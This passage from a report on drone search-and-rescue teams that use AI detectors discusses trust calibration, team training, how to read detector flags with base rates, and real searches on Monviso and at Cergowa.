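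The analyst's experience can also be misleading, because misses are harder to notice than false alarms. The analyst could become too annoyed by false alarms and too confident about the unflagged images.

### One unreliable drone among several

An error by one drone may reduce trust in the others, which researchers call the *pull-down effect*. Earlier studies had examined it only in laboratories, so Joseph Lyons and colleagues tested it on 13 experienced fighter pilots in a realistic cockpit simulator. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes the experiment.

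Each pilot flew six scenarios with four drones, making 24 drone observations. In four scenarios one drone made errors, and in the other two all four drones were reliable. The pilots had to watch for faults, report odd behaviour and choose one drone to strike a ground target.

The faulty drone didn't significantly lower trust in the reliable ones, but it increased workload because the pilots had to watch it more closely. Giving the drones different names and suggesting they had different capabilities made no significant difference. Pilots reported lower workload with drones they trusted more, although the trust may not have caused this, since a reliable drone is both easier to trust and less work.

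The result is encouraging, but 13 pilots are too few to rule out a moderate pull-down effect. Lyons said the findings need replication with other people and in other fields. A volunteer search team may be worse than fighter pilots at keeping track of which machine is at fault.

A pull-down effect isn't always a mistake, either. If all four drones run the same detector and one mistakes a tree stump for a person, the other three would probably do the same. The pilots' ability to judge each drone separately is useful only when the fault is specific to one drone, such as a damaged camera.

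Suppose a rescue team with one drone uses a language-model assistant that invents a radio message. The search leader should check the assistant's other summaries, but has no reason to doubt the detector, which works separately. If a planner uses those summaries as input, the leader should also check its routes, because the invented message may have affected them. After an error, the team should find out which other tools use the same software or data before deciding which of them to distrust.

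### How opinions of the AI spread

People also form opinions of an AI from what their teammates tell them about it. *Trust Propagation in Multi-Operator Multi-Autonomy (MOMA) Teams* (2025) tested this with 64 people, in pairs of friends and pairs of strangers. Over 15 sessions, each pair searched for threats with two simulated drones of different reliability. In both kinds of pair, one partner's trust in a drone influenced the other's. Friends trusted each other much more than strangers did, but they didn't influence each other's trust in the drones significantly more.

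This doesn't fit well with the model Guo and colleagues developed in a similar experiment with 15 pairs, using drones that were 90% and 60% accurate. After each session, the partners told each other how much they trusted the drone they had just used.

In the model, hearing a partner give a higher rating than one's own increases α, and hearing a lower one increases β. The increase equals the difference between the two ratings, multiplied by a personal weight and by one's trust in the partner. Suppose the search leader's trust in the detector is 0.80, with α at 4 and β at 1, and the analyst reports a trust of 0.30. If the leader's trust in the analyst is 0.9 and the weight is 2, β grows by 2 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9. The leader's trust in the detector falls to 4/(4 + 1.9), or about 0.68, even though the leader has not seen it make an error.

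Including the partner's ratings reduced the model's typical error from 0.085 to 0.057 for the better drone and from 0.107 to 0.082 for the worse one, on a scale from 0 to 1. But this version also has two extra weights per person and drone, which would help it fit the data even if partners had little influence. Testing it on ratings that weren't used to set the weights would have been better. The 2025 result also casts some doubt on the assumption that a partner's influence is proportional to trust in that partner, although a study of 32 pairs could easily have missed a modest difference between friends and strangers.

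Distrust of an AI may spread more easily than trust. It did so both within and between teams in an experiment by Duan and colleagues, in which 40 people worked on simulated drone reconnaissance in linked teams, each with two humans and one AI. People formed their opinion of their own team's AI by working with it, but were more easily swayed by what they heard about the other team's. A rescue team that takes over from another should therefore be careful with a warning such as "the detector is useless today".

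Teammates talk about real faults they have seen in the AI, so it is hard to separate the effect of the talk from the effect of the faults. *Less Trust, More Mirroring Words* (2025) can help with this because its 42 participants worked with an AI and a human trained to express high, neutral or low trust in it. The study examined participants' words for signs that the teammate's level of trust had spread to them. For a rescue team, it would be more useful to know whether the teammate's remarks led people to reject good advice or accept bad advice.

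Team members who discuss an AI system may still end up trusting it to different degrees. In *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams*, Renata and Lee simulated teams whose members use automation and discuss it. The members' trust didn't converge over time, and small early differences could lead to quite different levels of trust in the end. Renata and Lee had long missions such as deep-space exploration in mind, but a rescue unit that uses the same detector for years might show the same pattern.

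In the worked search, the analyst and the leader form different impressions of the detector from the start because of how the work is divided. The analyst opens every flag and rejects most of them. The leader hears only about the possible finds that pass this check, so the detector seems much more accurate than it is. A running tally on the leader's screen, such as "31 flags opened, 30 rejected", would correct this without showing the rejected pins. The tally is a simple form of the shared feedback display that Renata and Lee suggest, along with structured debriefs.

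The analyst should also describe the AI's errors and the circumstances in which they occurred. For example, the analyst could say "It flagged nine rocks on the scree and nothing else" rather than "I don't trust it", which gives no evidence. The leader can then judge where the problem applies.

A more dangerous problem is that each person may assume someone else has checked. Suppose the analyst wrongly accepts one false flag in five, and the leader, looking at the images alone, would accept the same share. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only one false flag in 25. If the leader just agrees with the analyst, the figure remains one in five, although the record shows two approvals. Even if both check, the true figure would probably lie between these, because a log shaped like a person can fool them both.

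*The Timing Dependencies of Trust* (2026) argues that a misleading AI can remove the advantage of combining several people's judgements. Combining them helps because people's errors are independent, but the AI can push everyone towards the same mistake. Giving more weight to confident members doesn't solve the problem, because the AI can make people confident in wrong answers.

None of these experiments measured how often team members wrongly assume that a colleague has checked. An easy precaution is for the analyst to say what they did ("I opened all three images and can see a boot") and for the leader to look at the images before asking how sure the analyst is. If the leader has no time to look, the log should record only one check.

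### Should designers aim at trust at all?

One could object that trust is the wrong target. A walker's survival depends on whether the team acts on the right advice, not on how anyone feels about the software. Trust ratings poorly predicted use among the aviators and had no clear link to performance in the simulated search. Designers could ignore trust and work directly on *correct reliance*, which means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

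The objection is right about what counts as success, so exercises where the organisers know the answers should report both the share of right recommendations that people accepted and the share of wrong ones they rejected. For the operator in the example, these are 94% and 25%, so most of the room for improvement is in rejecting wrong advice.

But trust is worth measuring too. Lee and See argue in *Trust in automation* that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex, or a situation too unexpected, for people to understand fully. Much of a real search is like this. Nobody knows during the mission which recommendations are right, so the team can't work out how much it should have relied on the software until later, if at all. Meanwhile, its members still have to decide whether to use the software and how much to check.

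The low correlations are also weaker evidence against a link between trust and behavior than they seem. They mostly compare different people, and one person may rate everything higher than another without behaving differently. A particular analyst may still check more when their trust drops. The study of aviators was small too, so it could have missed a real relationship.

Trust can also help explain an error. Suppose two analysts each accept 15 of 20 wrong recommendations. One believes the AI is almost never wrong, while the other distrusts it but has no time to check. A team that records only acceptance can't distinguish between them. Showing the first analyst the AI's error rate might help. The second needs fewer tasks or someone else to help check, and lowering their trust further wouldn't help.

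Designers may not need to perfect trust. The title of *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) calls for a move from repairing trust to "satisficing" it, which means settling for what is good enough. For a rescue team, trust is good enough when people check the advice most likely to be wrong and act promptly on the rest. Small differences in questionnaire scores don't matter if those decisions stay the same.

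## Training and testing the team before a mission

Team members need to know where the AI tends to fail so that they can check the advice most likely to be wrong. Training before a mission can therefore start with the AI's known errors. The team can then practise their messages, swap roles and finally train with unexpected disruptions. The evidence for each step comes from separate experiments, so the order is a matter of judgement.

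Much of this training was designed for all-human teams. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues, 2023) reports that the National Academies listed six research needs in this area. One of the most urgent was to test whether traditional team training works when a member is an AI.

### Learning the AI's known errors

A *model card* is a short document describing how an AI system works and what it does well and badly. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, tested whether reading one helps. Each of 60 participants flew a simulated aircraft alongside a second one controlled by a rule-based agent. In four-minute rounds, they identified targets and then flew within range of the hostile ones' weapons to identify those too. A third of the participants first read a six-page card about the agent, a third flew a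 practice round with it, and a third learned only the commands.

| | No introduction | Model card | Practice round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 1,275 | 1,287 | 1,295 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 236 | 140 | 253 |
| Quiz on the agent's behaviour (maximum 3) | 1.50 | 1.85 | 1.84 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the introductions did change how people used the agent. The agent's aircraft could survive more damage, so it made sense to give it the dangerous work, and both groups that received an introduction did this sooner than the others. The card readers took this furthest, with many giving the agent all the dangerous work. This earned a safe score of around 1,300 but ruled out the bonus for finishing early. Bowers and colleagues see this as excessive caution, though a rescue team might prefer steady results to a few excellent ones.

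People who had practised with the agent were more willing to let it choose its own priorities, because they had seen what it did. Several people who had not practised avoided that mode because they were afraid to experiment during a scored round. Eight of the 20 people who read a card needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Bowers and colleagues therefore recommend combining a document, structured training and free experimentation.

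Participants most valued knowing how the agent chose its next target and what it did better or worse than they did. Most found its exact formulas too complicated to use. Among participants who had an introduction, those with AI experience tended to score lower on the quiz (1.45 against 2.11), possibly because they assumed the agent worked like systems they already knew. Even a team's most technical member should therefore have the introduction.

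The participants came from a university, and nearly all played video games regularly. Their agent also followed fixed rules, whereas a detector's errors are harder to predict. For the worked search, a one-page card could list the terrain, lighting and flying heights in the detector's tests, its misses and false alarms in those tests, and the objects it most often mistakes for people. The analyst and the search leader could then look through images with known answers and guess how the detector responded to each one. The set must include people the detector missed, because the analyst would rarely discover those misses in ordinary use.

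### Practising the messages

Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, compared training in communication with training about the AI's weaknesses. They used the photography task described earlier, with an experimenter posing as the AI pilot. Thirty teams received half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission, and then flew five missions. The last four included faults. Ten teams received each kind of training:

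- *Basic training* covered the controls, the roles and the sequence of messages.
- *Coordination training* added slides that showed what information each teammate had and encouraged people to share what was essential. It also gave them an example to follow, because during practice the pilot sent or requested important information after 20 seconds instead of 60.
- *Trust-calibration training* added a warning that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes. During practice it was slow to respond, and a researcher told participants to send the message again.

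| Compared with basic training | Coordination training | Trust-calibration training |
|---|---|---|
| Overcoming the AI pilot's own mistakes | Better | No better |
| Overcoming failed links, displays or data | No better | No better |
| Speed of photographing targets | Faster | No significant difference |
| Information sent per request | More | No significant difference |
| Trust in the pilot after the last mission | No significant difference | Higher on a single question, but not on a longer questionnaire |

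Coordination training produced better results in the experiment, and it required only small changes to the slides and one practice mission. The slides and the mission changed together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The advantage in speed is less certain than the published p-value suggests, because the analysis appears to treat hundreds of photographed targets as independent observations, although they came from only 30 teams. The coordination teams also weren't significantly faster than the trust-calibration teams.

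*Training and verbal communications in human autonomy teaming*, an earlier paper by Johnson, Demir and colleagues on the same three kinds of training, reports that all the teams requested information at about the same rate, so the difference probably came from people volunteering more information.

The researchers had expected coordination training to help teams handle failed equipment and trust calibration to help them handle the pilot's mistakes. They suggest that the coordination teams had rehearsed only the routine sequence. When a link failed, a team had to send information by an unusual route, which none of the groups had practised.

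Trust calibration could do little to improve decisions in this task because only the AI pilot could fly the aircraft. People who distrusted it could either keep trying or give up. An image analyst who doubts the detector can open unflagged images, so the same training might be more useful for analysts. Johnson and colleagues interpret the steady trust rating as a sign of good calibration, but trust that stays steady through a series of faults could equally be too high. The experiment did not independently measure how much trust the AI pilot deserved.

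In 2010, Montijo evaluated extra crew-coordination training for US Air Force drone crews and found that some of the learning carried over to the job. He worked for a company that provides such training.

A rescue team could copy the coordination training by first going over what information each person has and who needs it. An experienced member could then play the search leader or the analyst in one exercise, volunteering information early and asking promptly for anything missing.

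### Swapping roles and breaking the routine

*Training adaptive teams* (Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen, 2010) compared three ways to train a team. In *cross-training*, people learn each other's jobs and so find out what their teammates need to know. In *procedural training*, teams learn a standard way of working. In *perturbation training*, trainers disrupt the usual way of working during practice, so team members have to find new ways to coordinate. The 26 all-human teams flew nine simulated drone missions, three of which tested how they adapted to something new.

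Perturbation-trained teams did significantly better than both other groups in two of the three tests. Cross-trained teams had the highest average in one test and gained the most knowledge of how the team worked. Procedurally trained teams were the least adaptable. These results support using disruptions as the last step, although only eight or nine teams received each kind of training and none included an AI.

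Changing who works with whom may also help. In *Team coordination dynamics* (2010), crews with a new mix of members adapted better to disruptions than crews that had stayed together. Gorman, Cooke and colleagues, in *Changes in team composition after a break*, found that mixing crews harmed performance only briefly. A rescue unit could therefore mix its crews in exercises and accept a few weaker sessions, but should avoid forming a completely new crew on the day of a search.

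For the worked search, the whole sequence might look like this.

| Step | Exercise | Ready for the next step when |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | Analyst and search leader predict what the detector did with images whose answers the trainer knows | Both can name conditions in which it is unreliable or untested |
| Messages | Team works through a recorded search using its message plan | The leader hears about each possible find without asking |
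| Roles | Leader opens flags for an hour, and analyst runs the search | Each can say what the other needs and when |
| Disruptions | Trainer cuts a radio, freezes the shared map or stops the detector without warning | The team notices and gets the message through another way |

Swapping roles also lets the leader see how many false flags the analyst normally rejects.

### Comparing the team with the people and the AI alone

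Training can make a team feel more capable without improving its results. To find out whether the AI helps, a unit should compare people alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same searches, with and without faults. Recorded images make this practical. McCarthy and colleagues surveyed 12 military experts, who were willing to accept stand-in tasks for research as long as teams had to work through a lot of incoming data to reach complex decisions.

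The comparison needs a few rules to be fair:

- People alone get the same images and time limit, but no flags.
- The AI alone needs a fixed rule for what counts as a report, such as its five highest-scoring flags. If every flag counted, a detector could do well simply by flagging almost everything.
- No crew sees the same images twice, because it would remember where the walker was. One crew works on a set with the detector and another works on it without.
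- Half the crews start with the detector and half without it, so that practice and tiredness don't favour one arrangement.
- Some searches contain no walker, since a team that knows there is always someone to find will search differently.
- Crews don't know when a fault will occur. A lost radio affects people alone as well as the team, whereas a detector fault affects only the AI and the team.

Suppose a unit runs 20 test searches with a walker in the images. To simulate the fault, the organiser removes the flags from all images of one kind of ground. The results below are invented.

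| Walkers found, out of 20 | Detector working normally | Detector faulty |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 12 | 12 |
| AI alone | 15 | 6 |
| Team | 17 | 9 |

People alone don't use the detector, so the same 12 finds appear in both columns. When the detector works, the team finds more walkers than people or the AI alone. When it fails, the team finds more than the AI alone but three fewer than people alone, probably because the analysts assumed that ground without flags was empty. The unit would have missed this drop if it had tested without faults or left out the people-alone row. With only 20 searches, a difference of three could easily be chance, so the unit should repeat the test before changing its procedures.

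### What to record

| Measure | What to record in the worked search |
|---|---|
| Correct outcomes | Whether the team found the walker in time, or correctly reported no find when there was no walker |
| Time | Minutes from the first image of the walker to the report, and from the report to the order to go |
| Missed detections | People the detector failed to flag, and separately, true flags the analyst rejected |
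| False detections | False flags, and separately, false flags the analyst reported to the leader |
| Information passed unasked | Updates people or software sent before a request, and the number of requests |
| Workload | The same short questionnaire straight after every run |
| Recovery time | Time from the start of a fault until someone notices, and from then until the team has a working alternative |

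The separate counts for misses and false detections show where to intervene. If the detector misses the walker, the team needs a better detector or more time to review unflagged images. If the analyst rejects a correct flag, a second reviewer may help more.

Johnson and colleagues measured how much team members volunteered information by dividing the number of times they sent it by the number of times they asked for it. A team that sends 30 updates and makes 10 requests scores 3. Two trained observers counted both during the missions, and their counts agreed closely. The ratio can mislead because it also rises when people stop asking for information they need, and because useless updates count as much as useful ones. A team should look at both counts and note which messages someone used in a decision.

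Johnson and colleagues recorded only whether a team recovered from a fault within a set time, usually seven minutes. This treats a recovery in 30 seconds the same as one in six minutes. Recording the actual time is more informative, as long as the results also include the number of teams that never recovered, since an average of recovery times leaves them out.

### Why thirty clean runs prove little

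If a team completes 30 test missions without a failure, its true failure rate could still be about 10%. Call the true rate *p*, and assume that the missions are independent and equally difficult. The chance of *n* missions without a failure is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At the upper limit for 95% confidence, this chance is 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small values of *p* the solution is approximately

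*p* = 3/*n*

When a team completes a series of test missions without a failure, the *rule of three* puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of missions. For 30 missions, that gives 10%, while the exact calculation gives 9.5%. A team that fails one mission in ten would still have about a 4% chance of completing 30 in a row. Five clean runs, a more typical number before a new tool goes into service, are compatible with a failure rate as high as 45%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 clean runs.

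The rule is optimistic if the missions are too similar. Thirty successful searches over summer grassland are little evidence that the team will succeed in snow. The rule also requires the team to decide in advance what counts as a failure, because otherwise people tend to explain failures away. If one of the 30 missions fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 15%.

A volunteer unit won't run 300 exercises, but it can run the detector alone on thousands of stored images overnight, which gives a much better estimate of the software's errors. The unit can then focus its few exercises with people on the conditions in which the detector did worst. The whole team's failure rate will still be uncertain, so the unit should keep a way of searching that doesn't depend on the AI.

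### The US Air Force's DASH trials

In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of trials called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third trial, seven development teams, six of them from industry, worked with American, British and Canadian operators in Las Vegas. The teams' software proposed *courses of action*, such as which way a bomber should approach and which other aircraft should support it. The military itself reported striking results on DVIDS, a US defence media service.

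| | AI software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce courses of action | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes |
| Courses of action judged viable and tactically valid | 97% for the best software | 48% |

The figures come from Colonel John Ohlund, who oversees the development of these capabilities and so has an interest in their success. The speed claim is fairly believable, because software can combine routes, fuel and timing very quickly, and planning time can be measured objectively. However, Ohlund also describes the software as "up to 90% faster", while a drop from 19 minutes to under one would save about 95% of the time. The two claims may refer to different comparisons.

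The viability figures are much harder to assess. The account omits who the judges were, whether they knew which courses of action came from software, how many they judged, and what criteria they used. If they judged 30 courses of action, 97% would mean 29 were viable. If the judges worked for the developers, or the criteria matched the rules built into the software, the comparison could be badly biased. The table also compares the best software with typical human performance. It would be fairer to use the average of all the software or include the best human planners.

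It is surprising that experienced operators produced unusable plans more than half the time. The scenario may have been unfamiliar, the deadline tight, or the scoring strict, but the published figures don't show which.

More importantly for a team, there is no figure for how people and software perform together. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, an operator in the trial, said some of the software's output was "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Someone then had to find and fix the other 20%. If that took ten minutes, the team would need about 11 minutes, compared with 19 without the software and one for the software alone. We would also want to know how often operators approved plans that the judges considered invalid. Nguyen said her trust in the software grew during the trial, but we don't know whether she got better at spotting its mistakes.

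The trial also can't show how the software would perform in the field. The simulation couldn't fully include weather, so the organisers introduced it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. Ohlund said his team observed no AI hallucinations, meaning incorrect or irrelevant output, but the account doesn't include the number of outputs checked. By the rule of three, even 100 carefully checked outputs with no hallucinations would be consistent with a true rate of 3%. At least some of the software's plans also failed the viability test, so it made errors even if it didn't hallucinate.

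The results justify further tests of AI planning software, preferably with independent judges who don't know who or what wrote each plan. The published comparison didn't include the joint team, so it can't show that the team makes better decisions.

### A drone that made no measurable difference

A 2026 Kansas State University thesis compared whole teams to test whether a small commercial drone, a DJI Mavic 2 Zoom, helped US Army company fire support teams, which find targets and request artillery fire. According to C-UAS Hub's *Small unmanned aerial vehicles with line of sight in the company*, teams with the drone did not differ significantly from teams with standard equipment in the area they could observe, the targets they detected or the time they took to process a fire mission.

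There are two likely reasons. The participants were inexperienced and their results varied widely, which would have hidden a moderate benefit. They could also see most of the targets directly, so they rarely used the drone and considered binoculars, maps and compasses quicker to use. The result is therefore weak evidence about targets behind a hill, where a drone should be most useful.

The variation that could have hidden a benefit from the drone could also have hidden a loss of speed, accuracy or situation awareness. C-UAS Hub calls it encouraging that no such loss was measured, but it would be inconsistent to treat that as good news while blaming inexperience for the lack of a measurable benefit.

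A rescue unit can avoid both problems by training people before testing them and by including some ground that nobody can see on foot. It should also log how often the team used the drone. If people don't fly it, average search times don't measure how well its camera or AI works, though the unit will have learned something about when its members find the drone worth launching.

### A profession or an extra duty

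Inexperience remains a problem if people do drone work on top of another job. In an opinion article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Major Lucas Ziller argues that the US Army needs a profession for this work. He writes that as AI takes over more of the flying, the job becomes checking the AI's detections, resolving conflicting reports and keeping the network running. During his brigade's deployment to the Middle East, a single processor at a launch site could take in up to 20 sensor feeds, and a whole brigade could face hundreds. He believes short courses and temporary assignments don't prepare soldiers for that, especially when the software may change during a single operation. He also wants commanders to learn enough about AI to know when to override it.

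Ziller has direct experience of the problem, but he doesn't compare specialists with part-time operators. The Kansas State result is consistent with his argument but doesn't confirm it, because the thesis didn't test experienced specialists either.

Defense One (2025) reported that the Army planned a new specialty combining drone operators and maintainers, along with a standard advanced course. In February 2026, the Army created the 15X career field for tactical drone specialists, according to a Modern War Institute article. Task & Purpose reported that about two-thirds of the first group will be new recruits.

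The remaining disagreement is largely about which branch these specialists should belong to. The Army put them in its aviation branch because larger drones share airspace with jets and helicopters, so their operators need to understand weather and air traffic control. Ziller would leave the larger drones to aviation but train specialists for the small ones within infantry and other ground combat branches, where they would work permanently with the units they support. The Modern War Institute's *Want to Maximize Drone Integration in Close Combat* also favours specialists in the infantry, but cites an earlier proposal to leave the operation of some systems to soldiers as an additional duty.

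A volunteer rescue team can require people to qualify for a role and keep practising it, even though it can't create a career field. Similarly, the NWCG (2024), which coordinates US wildfire agencies, publishes drone standards that include inspections and approvals for pilots, though each agency decides whether to adopt them. A rescue team using AI should also set requirements for the image analyst, whose job changes most when the team starts using a detector. After every software update, the analyst should rerun a fixed set of test images and relearn the detector's errors, because the new version may make errors where the old one made none.

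## Checking an AI detection and deciding whether to act

An analyst who knows the detector's error rates can work out how likely a flag is to be correct. In the example search, four images show the walker, and the detector flags 90% of such images, or about 3.6 true flags. It also flags 2% of the 1,996 empty images, or about 40 false flags. So about 8% of the flagged images show the walker.

That is low for a detector with such good error rates. Empty images outnumber images of the walker by 499 to 1, so even a small error rate on them produces most of the flags. A better detection rate would hardly help. Even if the detector flagged all four images of the walker, the share of true flags would rise only to 9%. Cutting the false-flag rate from 2% to 0.2% would raise that share to 47%.

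Checking 43 or 44 flagged images at 30 seconds each takes about 22 minutes. Viewing all 2,000 images at 10 seconds each would take 5.6 hours. The detector saves about five hours only because the analyst doesn't look at the other 1,956 or so images.

Even looking at everything wouldn't guarantee a find. *Automatyczna detekcja ludzi na zdjęciach lotniczych realizowana przez system SARUAV*, a slide deck about the Polish detector, cites a 2007 study by Croft and colleagues in which people searching the ground from the air could not reliably cover their assigned area.

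### What it means to find nothing

Suppose the analyst checks every flag and none shows the walker. How likely is it that the walker is in the area after all? The answer needs three more assumptions:

- Before the flight, the odds that the walker was in the area were even.
- A walker in the area has a 60% chance of being visible from the air. Otherwise trees, rocks or a gully hide them.
- The four images succeed or fail together. They show the same person in the same light and posture, so whatever defeats the detector in one probably defeats it in the others.

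In 100 such searches, the results would on average be as follows.

| Where the walker is | Searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| In the area, visible and flagged | 27 | Found |
| In the area and visible, but not flagged | 3 | Nothing |
| In the area, but hidden from the air | 20 | Nothing |
| Somewhere else | 50 | Nothing |

Of the 73 searches that find nothing, 23 have the walker in the area. The chance has therefore fallen from 50% to 23/73, or about 32%. In general, if *p* is the chance before the flight, *v* the chance of being visible and *d* the chance that the detector flags a visible person, the chance afterwards is

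*p*(1 − *vd*) / (1 − *pvd*)

This assumes the analyst recognises the walker in a true flag. If the analyst wrongly rejected the walker one time in ten, the result would be 34%.

The formula also shows which improvements are worth making.

| Change to the worked search | Chance that the walker is still in the area |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Detector never misses a visible person | 29% |
| Detector misses half of them, for instance on untested snow | 41% |
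| Open ground, 95% chance of being visible | 13% |
| Dense forest, 20% chance of being visible | 45% |

A perfect detector would lower the figure by only three percentage points, because most of the remaining risk is that the walker is hidden. Over dense forest, the leader learns almost nothing from the flight, however good the software is.

Repeating the same flight doesn't help much, for the same reason. A walker under a tree at two o'clock is probably still there at three. If the detector gets another chance to spot anyone in view but the trees hide the same ground, the chance after a second empty result is about 29%, rather than the 17% calculated by treating the flights as independent. Sending a dog team or searchers on foot into the trees would be more informative, because they don't depend on a view from above.

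The table of 100 searches also helps the leader decide whether to review the unflagged images. After an empty result, the chance that the walker is in one of them is only 3 in 73, or about 4%. Over snow, where the detector might miss half of all visible people, it would be about 18%. If each place appears in about four overlapping images, viewing every fourth image covers the ground once and takes 1.4 hours, instead of 5.4 hours for all 1,956.

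Finally, the 8% was optimistic because it applies only if the walker is in the photographs, and before the flight the chance of that was only 30%. Allowing for this, an unopened flag has a less than 3% chance of showing the walker.

In both of the real searches in this report, searchers found nothing in an area where the missing man was later found. At Cergowa, patrols on foot and on quad bikes began by checking the roads, paths and streams between the planning point and the place where a neighbour had last seen him. The coordinates that Niedzielski and colleagues published place him between those two points, about 265 metres from the planning point. He may have moved during the night, but his family said he couldn't stand up after a fall. On Monviso, ExplorersWeb reported, helicopters, drones and dogs searched the north and west faces in September 2024 without finding Nicola Ivaldo, who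 was on the north face.

### A procedure for checking a flag

A false flag that gets past the analyst can send the ground team to the wrong hillside, and a true one that the analyst rejects may never get a second look. The following procedure is a suggestion for the worked search:

1. *Look at the raw image before the AI's label.* The software first shows the whole photograph without a box. The analyst notes anything that could be a person, then turns the box on. If the analyst has seen nothing after about ten seconds, the box shows where to look, but the note should say that the box came first.
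2. *Look for a second view.* The analyst opens the overlapping photographs of the same spot, or a thermal image if there is one.
3. *Fly back.* If the flag is still unclear, the drone operator returns to the place, flies lower and looks from another angle.
4. *Record the doubt.* The analyst writes "possible: dark shape, about the right length, no limbs visible, same in two images" rather than just "yes" or "no".
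5. *Pass it to the search leader.* The report includes the coordinates, what the analyst saw, and which checks nobody has done yet.

If the picture clearly shows a person lying in the grass, the team can go straight to the last step. The middle steps are for doubtful cases.

The second view is usually available already, because the SARUAV instructions call for photographs that overlap by about 80% along the flight path and 60–70% between neighbouring paths. They also call for a resolution of 2 centimetres per pixel or better, at which a person 1.7 metres tall lying flat is about 85 pixels long. That should be enough to tell an unobscured person from most rocks.

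A second flag on the same shape, in an overlapping image, is weaker evidence if the detector is likely to repeat its mistakes. A rock that looks like a person in one photograph will often look like one in the next. If the first flag leaves an 8% chance that the shape is a person, and false flags recur half the time, the second flag raises that chance only to about 15%. It would raise it to about 82% if false flags occurred at random.

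A view from a different sensor or angle is better evidence than another flag from the same camera. A thermal camera responds to heat instead of shape, so a rock that the detector flags as a person may not look like one in a thermal image. But thermal cameras can also miss people, so a thermal image with no warm spot shouldn't overrule a clear photograph. Niedzielski and colleagues warn that thermal imaging can fail on hot days, and at Cergowa an analyst had watched thermal video in the early morning and found nobody.

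### Two people looking at the same box

If two people check a flag by looking at the same enlarged patch with the same yellow box around it, the team gets much less than two independent checks. The box influences where both people look and what they expect to see. A blurred photograph or a shadow that resembles a leg misleads both in the same way. The second person often also knows the first person's answer.

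To make the second check more independent, the analyst could send the full photograph without a box or a comment, mixed in with four unflagged photographs. The second person says which image, if any, shows a person, and points to the spot. Someone guessing would choose the right image one time in five, and would be unlikely to point to the right spot. If the second person finds the same shape, the leader can have more confidence in the detection.

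This makes the two opinions more independent, but both people are still looking at the same photograph. When lives depend on the answer, taking another photograph is usually more useful than getting a third opinion.

### Dozens of flags on Monviso

The recovery of Nicola Ivaldo's body in July 2025 followed much of this procedure. More than fifty rescuers and a helicopter had searched for him in 2024, according to Infobae's *Un algoritmo, miles de fotos y un rescate* (2026), which draws on a BBC report. The later search used 2,600 drone images, taken from about 50 metres away and covering 183 hectares of the mountain. Software checked them for colours and textures that didn't fit the surroundings.

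The software returned dozens of alerts, according to *Como un píxel rojo en la nieve*, a second-hand account in the Argentine newspaper El Litoral. Odd rocks or plastic litter can trigger such alerts. Saverio Isola, one of the drone pilots, told the BBC that the software can also "hallucinate" finds, so people with expert knowledge have to decide which places to check first. El Litoral says the team narrowed the alerts to three places, one of which contained a red object. No other account consulted here gives the figure of three, but in all of them people chose where to look next.

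After a day of fog, the pilots flew the drone back on 31 July and confirmed that the object was the helmet, according to DroneXL's account of Isola's interview with Wired. They told the coordination centre, and a fire brigade helicopter recovered the body.

Only one of dozens of alerts was correct, so the share of true alerts was probably a few per cent, similar to that in the worked search. The return flight let the team rule out litter without sending anyone into a ravine above a hanging glacier. Waiting out the fog did little harm because Ivaldo had been missing for ten months. If a missing person might still be alive, a two-day wait for a second photograph could be fatal, and the leader would have to consider sending people on weaker evidence.

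The case also shows how much detection depends on what is visible. Ivaldo was dressed in black and partly covered by snow, so a detector trained on human shapes might well have missed him. The colour detector picked out his red helmet, even in shadow, but it could have missed a grey one. Asking the family what the missing person was wearing would therefore help the team decide how much to trust an empty result.

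DroneXL overstates the time saved when it says that people would have needed months to review the images. Reviewing 2,600 images would take a little over seven hours at 10 seconds each, or 43 hours at a minute each. The software was clearly faster, but it saved closer to a working day or week than months. Searching the face on foot, though, might well have taken weeks.

### At least 78 false hits at Cergowa

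SARUAV's rescue of a living man in 2021 has better figures, because the rescuers and the software's makers published the hits for each flight.

| Flight | Photographs | Hits | Analyst's checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:59 | 133 | 4 | 16 s |
| 13:26 (showed the man) | 121 | 32 | 2 min 15 s |
| 13:42 | 308 | 22 | 1 min 44 s |
| 14:52 | 220 | 23 | 2 min 2 s |

The man appeared in only three photographs, so at most three of the 81 hits (under 4%) were true. The software selected many wrong photographs as well as the right one, which a person then picked out. An article on pbu2020.eu, the website of the cross-border programme that paid for the drones, nevertheless says that the software "unerringly" selected the right photograph.

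The first flight produced about three false hits per 100 photographs and the second at least 24, although the drone took off less than half an hour later in the same district. A detector's average error rate is therefore a poor guide to how long the next batch will take to check. The man appeared in photographs from the flight with the most hits, but the analyst suspended the checking before confirming the sighting. The account does not explain why. An analyst who has just rejected a long run of false hits might easily conclude that the rest of the batch is worthless, although each remaining hit is no less likely to be the missing person.

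Niedzielski and colleagues also recommend that the pilot and the analyst work away from outsiders. This is sensible because a bystander who calls out "there he is" makes an independent check impossible. The researchers estimate that ten groups of three people would have needed at least two hours to search the same 95–100 hectares. A few minutes of checking seems short by comparison, though the ground groups would also have looked under the trees.

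### Checking advice from a language model

A person can compare a flag with a photograph, but checking an instruction such as "go north, then through the red door" takes more effort. In *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue*, Oveisi and Manjunatha (2026) recorded where people looked while following such instructions in a simple computer game.

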